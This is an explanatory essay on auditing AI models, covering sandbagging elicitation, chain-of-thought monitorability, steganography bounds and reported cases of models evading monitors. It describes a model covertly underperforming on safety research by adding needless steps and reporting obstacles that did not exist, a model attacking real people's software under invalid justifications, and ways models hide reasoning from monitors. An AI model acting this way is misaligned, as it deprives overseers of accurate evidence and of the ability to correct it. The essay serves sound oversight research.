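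If a model answers correctly one time in 1,000 and training samples eight answers to each of ten questions, there is only an 8% chance that any of the 80 answers is correct, so training will probably have no correct answers to build on. If the rate were one in ten, about eight would be correct.

Supervised training can provide that first increase because it pushes the model directly towards the demonstrated answers, so the model doesn't have to produce a correct one by itself. When the blue team trained on a supervisor's demonstrations before using reinforcement learning, it recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, even with Llama as the supervisor. The supervised stage also weakened the model's ability to fool the supervisor. Greenblatt and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning in 2024, but they could recognise a good answer and also relied on demonstrations, which could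 be poor only up to a point.

These results depend on the model being unable to tell training from real use. A model that can tell will answer correctly during training, which leaves nothing to correct, and go back to sandbagging afterwards. With Llama as the supervisor, giving the model cues that distinguished training from real use reduced recovery from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, reinforcement learning partly reversed the gains from the supervised stage. This is a serious weakness because current models often recognise tests.

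A model that learned to sandbag in ordinary training might also be harder to unlock than one that researchers locked on purpose. Taylor and colleagues give the same warning about their own models, and The Decoder adds that Ryd and colleagues' study used only short, single-step tasks.

### What the auditor now needs

When a model sandbags, an auditor can't measure its abilities with queries alone and needs permission to train it. Outside auditors of commercial models seldom have that permission, though Casper and colleagues and Apollo Research have both asked for it. If the developer runs the training instead, the auditor has to trust that it used the right model and trained it properly. To make training resemble real use, the auditor must also know the instructions, formats and tools the developer uses in its products.

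The auditor also needs correct answers from the task under test. One may be enough, but for a dangerous ability, that answer could be a worked solution to a problem that few experts can solve and that nobody wants to circulate. More answers make recovery more reliable but are also more likely to teach the model something new. The blue team in the auditing game used only one to limit that risk, although the rules allowed sixteen.

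Computing time grows with the number of tasks, because a model like Oak can hide a single ability and the auditor has to train it separately on every task that matters. The final game required verdicts on 21 combinations of model and test. An auditor who saved ten versions of the model in each training run and scored each version on 100 questions would need 21,000 answers, and a single answer to a hacking exercise can involve many steps. The blue team never trained Yew, and Taylor and colleagues think that training it would probably have cleared it of suspicion.

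Training a model on demonstrations still takes far less effort than searching for a password. No auditor could realistically guess a random 128-bit string, but one demonstration can release the ability behind it. Training avoids the search because it changes how the model answers ordinary questions, and because the auditor already knows which ability to look for. It helps much less against a backdoor whose harmful behaviour nobody has thought of, since the auditor has no correct demonstration to train on.

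The auditor can't confirm that training recovered all of a model's withheld abilities. Taylor and colleagues knew the full performance of their sandbagging models because they had the passwords that unlocked it. In a real audit, a model that stops improving may have reached its limit or may still be withholding some ability.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations. Some tasks that those people can't do are still easy to check. Even if nobody knows how to break into a particular computer system, an auditor can see whether a model has done it. Auditors can then use reinforcement learning to reward success, provided the model tries well enough to succeed occasionally.

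For other tasks, such as judging whether a research plan is sound, an auditor may not be able to write a good answer or recognise one. Ryd and colleagues found that demonstrations from a much weaker model were still useful, which gives some hope for these tasks. But they could measure how much ability they had recovered only because they had the right answers.

An auditor can also unlock the model on questions with known answers and hope that the effect carries over to others. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a similar method, which shifts the model's activations along one direction. Accuracy stays low until the activations come close to those of an honest reference, then recovers. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest scores, about as much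 as fine-tuning. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge that the model was withholding.

The auditor would therefore not need the answers to the hazardous questions. But the direction differed depending on whether the sandbagging came from prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the auditor might have to work out how the model came to sandbag. If the model answers school science questions honestly, the auditor may also have no contrast from which to find the direction.

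A strategic model would have good reason to answer honestly whenever an auditor could catch it lying. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained a model to behave this way when it looks for security flaws in code. It reports the types of flaw that a weaker model acting as its overseer usually finds, but not the types the overseer usually misses. It would therefore seem competent and honest to an auditor who tested it on known flaws of the first kind.

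Finke and colleagues also trained the model to resist prompting and retraining, because most earlier sandbagging models stopped sandbagging when retrained. They report that it was substantially more robust than those models, but they rate its resistance to training as only partial and did not try to make it withstand every method.

The researchers' overseer saw only the model's final reports. The researchers themselves could tell that the model had noticed a flaw it didn't report, because the correct answer often appeared in its chain of thought.

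## Whether a model's written reasoning stays readable

A chain of thought like the one that exposed Finke and colleagues' model is easy to collect as evidence, because the model writes it anyway and the auditor only has to read it. But the auditor has to assume that the text contains the reasoning behind the model's actions, and that the model would still write that reasoning down if it were incriminating.

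UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch it misbehaving. A monitor is usually another AI model that reads the system's reasoning, its actions or both.

### What honest reasoning is worth

Suppose a model considers a forbidden shortcut in its written reasoning in one run in 50 but takes it in only one run in 1,000. An auditor who sees only the model's actions needs 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of catching the problem, while one who also reads its reasoning needs 149. The reasoning can also show whether an act was deliberate. A bug that the model planted in a program looks the same as one it introduced by mistake, so the auditor can't tell which it is unless the model wrote down why.

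METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor catch it doing a secret side task alongside an ordinary one, such as looking up an election result on Wikipedia. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the monitor's catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an auditor can't assume that one model's reasoning is as informative as another's.

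OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change something in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. In the second, the monitor must identify the steps the model took to reach a solution. In the third, it must predict a property of the output, such as whether code cheats. The score rewards a monitor both for flagging real cases and for leaving the others unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything gets no credit. Monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and outputs, and long reasoning was generally easier to monitor than short reasoning.

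In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere warned that this advantage might not last. Their position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), recommends monitoring as one safety method among several and asks developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Crouse (2025), in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, quotes the paper's open question of how much of the present readability comes from "necessity" and how much from "propensity". If a model cannot complete a task without writing its reasoning down, the auditor can count on finding some reasoning to read. If the model only tends to write its reasoning down, a change in training could end that tendency without making the model less capable.

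### Three ways the text can fail

A model that decides to fail a test on purpose might conceal the decision in any of these ways. In unwritten reasoning, it makes the decision within its activations and writes nothing about it. In selective reasoning, it might write several pages about the problem but leave the decision out, or give a false reason for its answer. In steganographic reasoning, it writes what looks like an honest attempt but contains a message, hidden from the auditor, that the model itself reads and uses later.

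A model's written reasoning can be selective without a plan to deceive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted the answers of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. In another test, the model could complete coding tasks only by breaking a constraint. Astra tended to describe its workaround as a normal way of organising code, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a bypass. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate obfuscation.

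A more serious case occurred at AISI in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a cyber evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The reasoning was readable, but a monitor that accepted the stated justification would have classed the attack as an innocent mistake.

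### How well a text can hide a message

The cryptographer Christian Cachin gave a standard definition of secure steganography in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998). Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent writer produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a writer who is hiding a message produces it. The relative entropy between the two is

D = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

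which is zero only if P and Q are identical. In that case every text is exactly as likely to come from one writer as from the other. No reader of the text alone can tell them apart, however much they read. This is a stronger guarantee than the one for cryptographic backdoors, because it holds even against unlimited computing power.

If D is small but not zero, evidence builds up slowly. The relative entropies of independent texts add together, and a reader who wants at most 5% false alarms and 5% misses needs a total of at least 3.8 bits. If D is 0.001 bits per text, that takes at least 3,800 texts, and the reader must also know both distributions precisely.

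A perfectly hidden message has to fit inside the text's unpredictability. The measure of this is the entropy,

H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

If an innocent writer could have written a passage in eight equally likely ways, its entropy is 3 bits, and the passage can distinguish at most eight hidden messages. If the context dictates every word, the entropy is zero and the passage can't carry a hidden message. At an average of one bit per word, 1,000 words can hide at most 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary computer text. Long reasoning therefore gives a model more room to hide messages in its text, although it also gives an honest model more chances to reveal something.

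The definition applies only to people who do nothing but read the text. An auditor who can alter the text, or examine the activations of the model that wrote it, may still find the message.

### Rewriting the text

One alteration is paraphrasing, in which a trusted second model rewrites the reasoning in its own words and the suspect model has to continue from the rewritten version. Rewriting can't add information about a hidden message, and it destroys whatever depended on the exact wording. A message carried by the meaning can survive, because the paraphraser has to preserve the meaning.

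Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing as a defence in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023). They trained language models to reason in an encoded form that improved the models' answers but that a human reader couldn't follow. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even their best encoding to at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text, enough to distinguish eight possibilities in roughly 170 English words. At that rate, 30,000 words could still carry about 540 bits, or 67 characters, which is enough for a short instruction. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it describes 2023 models and encodings that the researchers made themselves. A later model might find an encoding that survives paraphrasing better.

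Paraphrasing also works as a test. If a model solves problems with its own reasoning but fails when given a faithful paraphrase of it, the exact wording probably helped it solve them. The auditor first has to rule out a careless paraphrase, which is easiest with an honest model of similar ability for comparison.

### Measuring what a reader can do with a text

Cachin's definition requires the auditor to know how innocent text is distributed, and nobody knows this for a language model's reasoning. The only samples come from models like the one under suspicion. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring how useful a text is to different readers. In simplified form,

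steganographic gap = (gain to a reader who can decode the text) − (gain to a reader who can't),

where a reader's gain is how much better it performs a task with the text than without it.

Suppose a copy of the suspect model and an outside reader each score 25% by guessing on a set of four-option questions. When given the suspect model's reasoning, the copy scores 90%, a gain of 65 points, while the outside reader scores 30%, a gain of 5. The gap between their gains is 60 points. If the reasoning were honest and clear, both might score 90%, and the gap would be zero.

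This gives the auditor something to measure without a sample of innocent text. But the two readers must be equally capable in other ways. A physicist gets more from a colleague's terse notes than a layperson does, even though the colleague has hidden nothing. As models become more capable than the readers available to check them, innocent text could produce a gap for the same reason. The auditor also needs a reader that can decode the text. The most obvious candidate is the suspect model, which might underperform when it recognises the test.

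### Hiding and controlling reasoning on request

Current models seem far from the perfect concealment that is possible in theory. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues found that leading models normally could not hide even a short message from a monitor, but could if they had a private place to work and could agree on an encoding beforehand. Some models could do basic encoded reasoning on a simple problem that required tracking a changing state, but they could rarely disguise it as ordinary text.

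To hide its reasoning, a model has to control what it writes while still solving the problem. *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* (Shivam, March 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and several universities measured this ability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding a certain keyword. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction. Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models acknowledged the keyword rule and then kept using the word.

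Following such an instruction doesn't in itself hide anything. The test is an early warning, based on the assumption that a model that can't keep one word out of its text would struggle to keep a plan out. The researchers were cautiously encouraged by the low scores.

Six months later, the results were worse. OpenAI compared only reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because longer texts are harder to control. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The figures cover three sets of questions and one band of lengths, so they are not directly comparable with the March scores, but the rise across the three models is very large. In one example, the researchers told Astra to think about anything except the question, which was about a historical figure's nickname. Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk and still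 answered correctly.

Length still makes control harder. If slips occurred at a constant rate, a model that kept control of 60.9% of texts of about 1,000 tokens would keep control of 0.7% of texts ten times as long. The real decline may be less steep, since OpenAI reports that Astra can write very long reasoning under complicated constraints.

OpenAI doesn't know why control has improved so much. In Astra, unlike in earlier models, it rose particularly during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text in training, and quite confident that a change of architecture isn't responsible. It found that control rose along with the model's ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning.

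### Problems solved without writing

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to set out how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. AISI then tracked several of the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. In its second report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

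The clearest change is in unwritten reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems and had them answer without writing out any working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any earlier model had solved were estimated to take about 6 minutes.

A separate estimate is similar and shows how uncertain such figures are. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses Astra's results without written reasoning on 37 benchmarks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers had too few hard tasks to find the limit of its ability. Fitting a curve to the short-answer results alone gave 150 minutes. When they added ten imaginary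 benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on them, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. They judge that the figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. They cite an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics, somewhat below the one reported in December. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

The 19-minute limit is generous because it is the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time. On the same curve, Astra succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about a minute and a half. A plan that required ten 19-minute steps in a row, each with an even chance of success, would work about one time in 1,000. A model that could retry failed steps without anyone noticing would do better.

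The same researchers found that meaningless text can help a model compute. Adding 500 tokens of counting to each question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points from 77%. If a model can use padding in the same way in its own reasoning, it can do extra computation that the text doesn't record. The padding would contain no hidden message for a paraphrase to disrupt or a monitor to decode.

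### Erosion or a limit that still holds

AISI also found, according to 凤凰网, that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no data on how often models do it in real use. In a simulated test, recent models were also better than earlier ones at acting without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

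Those who think models' written reasoning is becoming less readable can cite evidence from several developers. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra writes less and more often writes nothing. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better still at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now", The Stack reports. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year such monitoring very probably won't be able to do the job developers now use it for.

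TNW (2026) describes reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the company deliberately made Astra's workings less visible in order to improve its abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His worry is reasonable, because if competitors believe that readable reasoning reduces performance and that OpenAI has given it up, they have a reason to do the same.

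The more hopeful reading depends on long hidden reasoning being difficult. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can do steganographic reasoning. The model seems unable to conceal its reasoning when a task requires writing it out, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks it can do without written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a simulated company system and hide it, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions, and was tuned to catch as much as possible, missed almost nothing. Jordan Taylor, the lead author of both AISI reports, gave a similar personal view in May, before Astra's release. He wrote that AIs that deliberately do bad things "can usually be caught", though he also thought that overseers might be "playing on easy-mode".

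*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* disputes OpenAI's confidence about steganography and says several of the company's claims about what Astra cannot do are unjustified. Failing to find hidden messages is weak evidence when the best ones are undetectable, but an auditor can look for their effects instead. If a model forced to write about something irrelevant solves only the problems it can also solve with no writing, it isn't using the irrelevant text to reason. A model could fail this test on purpose, a weakness shared by Anthropic's tests of secrecy. On the benchmarks for writing and decoding hidden messages in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra did about as well as GPT-5.5, while its scores on many reasoning tasks rose sharply. So far, steganography doesn't appear to be improving as fast as unwritten reasoning.

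How much a model's written reasoning reveals depends on how much thought the misbehaviour takes. A model probably still can't plan an elaborate theft over several days without writing down some of its reasoning, but deciding to do a task badly takes little thought. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes how OpenAI's researchers encountered such underperformance when they used Astra for safety research. Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

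The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and some as work on improving AI capabilities. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the difference was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse them openly. The cause matters a good deal for judging the model's alignment, but less to an auditor, who is missing evidence in either case.

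Many short stretches of unwritten thought may also add up to longer planning. A commenter on the estimate of Astra's abilities pointed out that an agent on a long task can repeat a few minutes of silent planning any number of times. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour is too little for real long-term planning against good monitors. Nobody has yet measured how well a model can carry a hidden plan from one stretch to the next. It would have to reconstruct the plan each time, keep it in some form that monitors don't recognise, or leave itself notes, which an auditor could find.

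### What the auditor has to add

In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI concludes that auditors must examine more than the chain of thought. The easiest addition is a full record of the model's actions. OpenAI thinks this record alone would expose many highly destructive acts, but it reveals much less about whether poor work is deliberate.

Controlled comparisons can find such faults, but they require many scored items. To distinguish a true success rate of 10% from one of 16%, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor needs about 490 independently scored items in each version of the task. A single sentence disclosing the fault in the model's reasoning could have raised the same suspicion. The auditor must also think of the comparison in advance. OpenAI's researchers ran theirs only after noticing something odd in their own work.

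An auditor needs control over how a model generates text to paraphrase its reasoning or to measure which tasks it can do silently. The measurement requires stopping the model from reasoning in text, and must be repeated for every new model. OpenAI has no plans to offer a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning. The independent estimate instead used low reasoning effort and a prompt that demanded an immediate answer, and recorded no hidden reasoning tokens. An auditor could use that estimate to decide which dangers the written reasoning can still rule out. A harmful task should leave a trace in the reasoning if it is far beyond what the model can do silently, but might not if the model can easily do it silently.

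Activations are the obvious place to look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and developers have already used them to find unstated evaluation awareness. OpenAI is investigating activation-based monitors and confessions, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. But probes of activations are still hard to validate on unknown faults, and models often don't confess to conduct they regard as permitted.

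Developers can also spend more to keep the text informative. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, shows that asking a model follow-up questions, and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies, improves detection. Developers can also replace a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model may perform as well and its text is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls such a cost a "monitorability tax". Regardless of the size of this tax, IAPS wants developers to publish monitorability results with each model, and governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance with any future rules.

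A commercial developer will be tempted to avoid the tax, and an auditor can't tell from the text alone whether it has. If training penalises incriminating reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it while continuing the behaviour, which makes the text look cleaner than before. To rule this out, an outside auditor needs the training records, including what the developer rewarded and whether any grader could see the reasoning. An embedded assessor could check OpenAI's assurance that it applied no significant pressure of this kind to Astra, but a black-box auditor could not.

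OpenAI says it will not let monitoring degrade further "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models stay aligned in unfamiliar situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit, so an outside auditor has no figure to check the company against.
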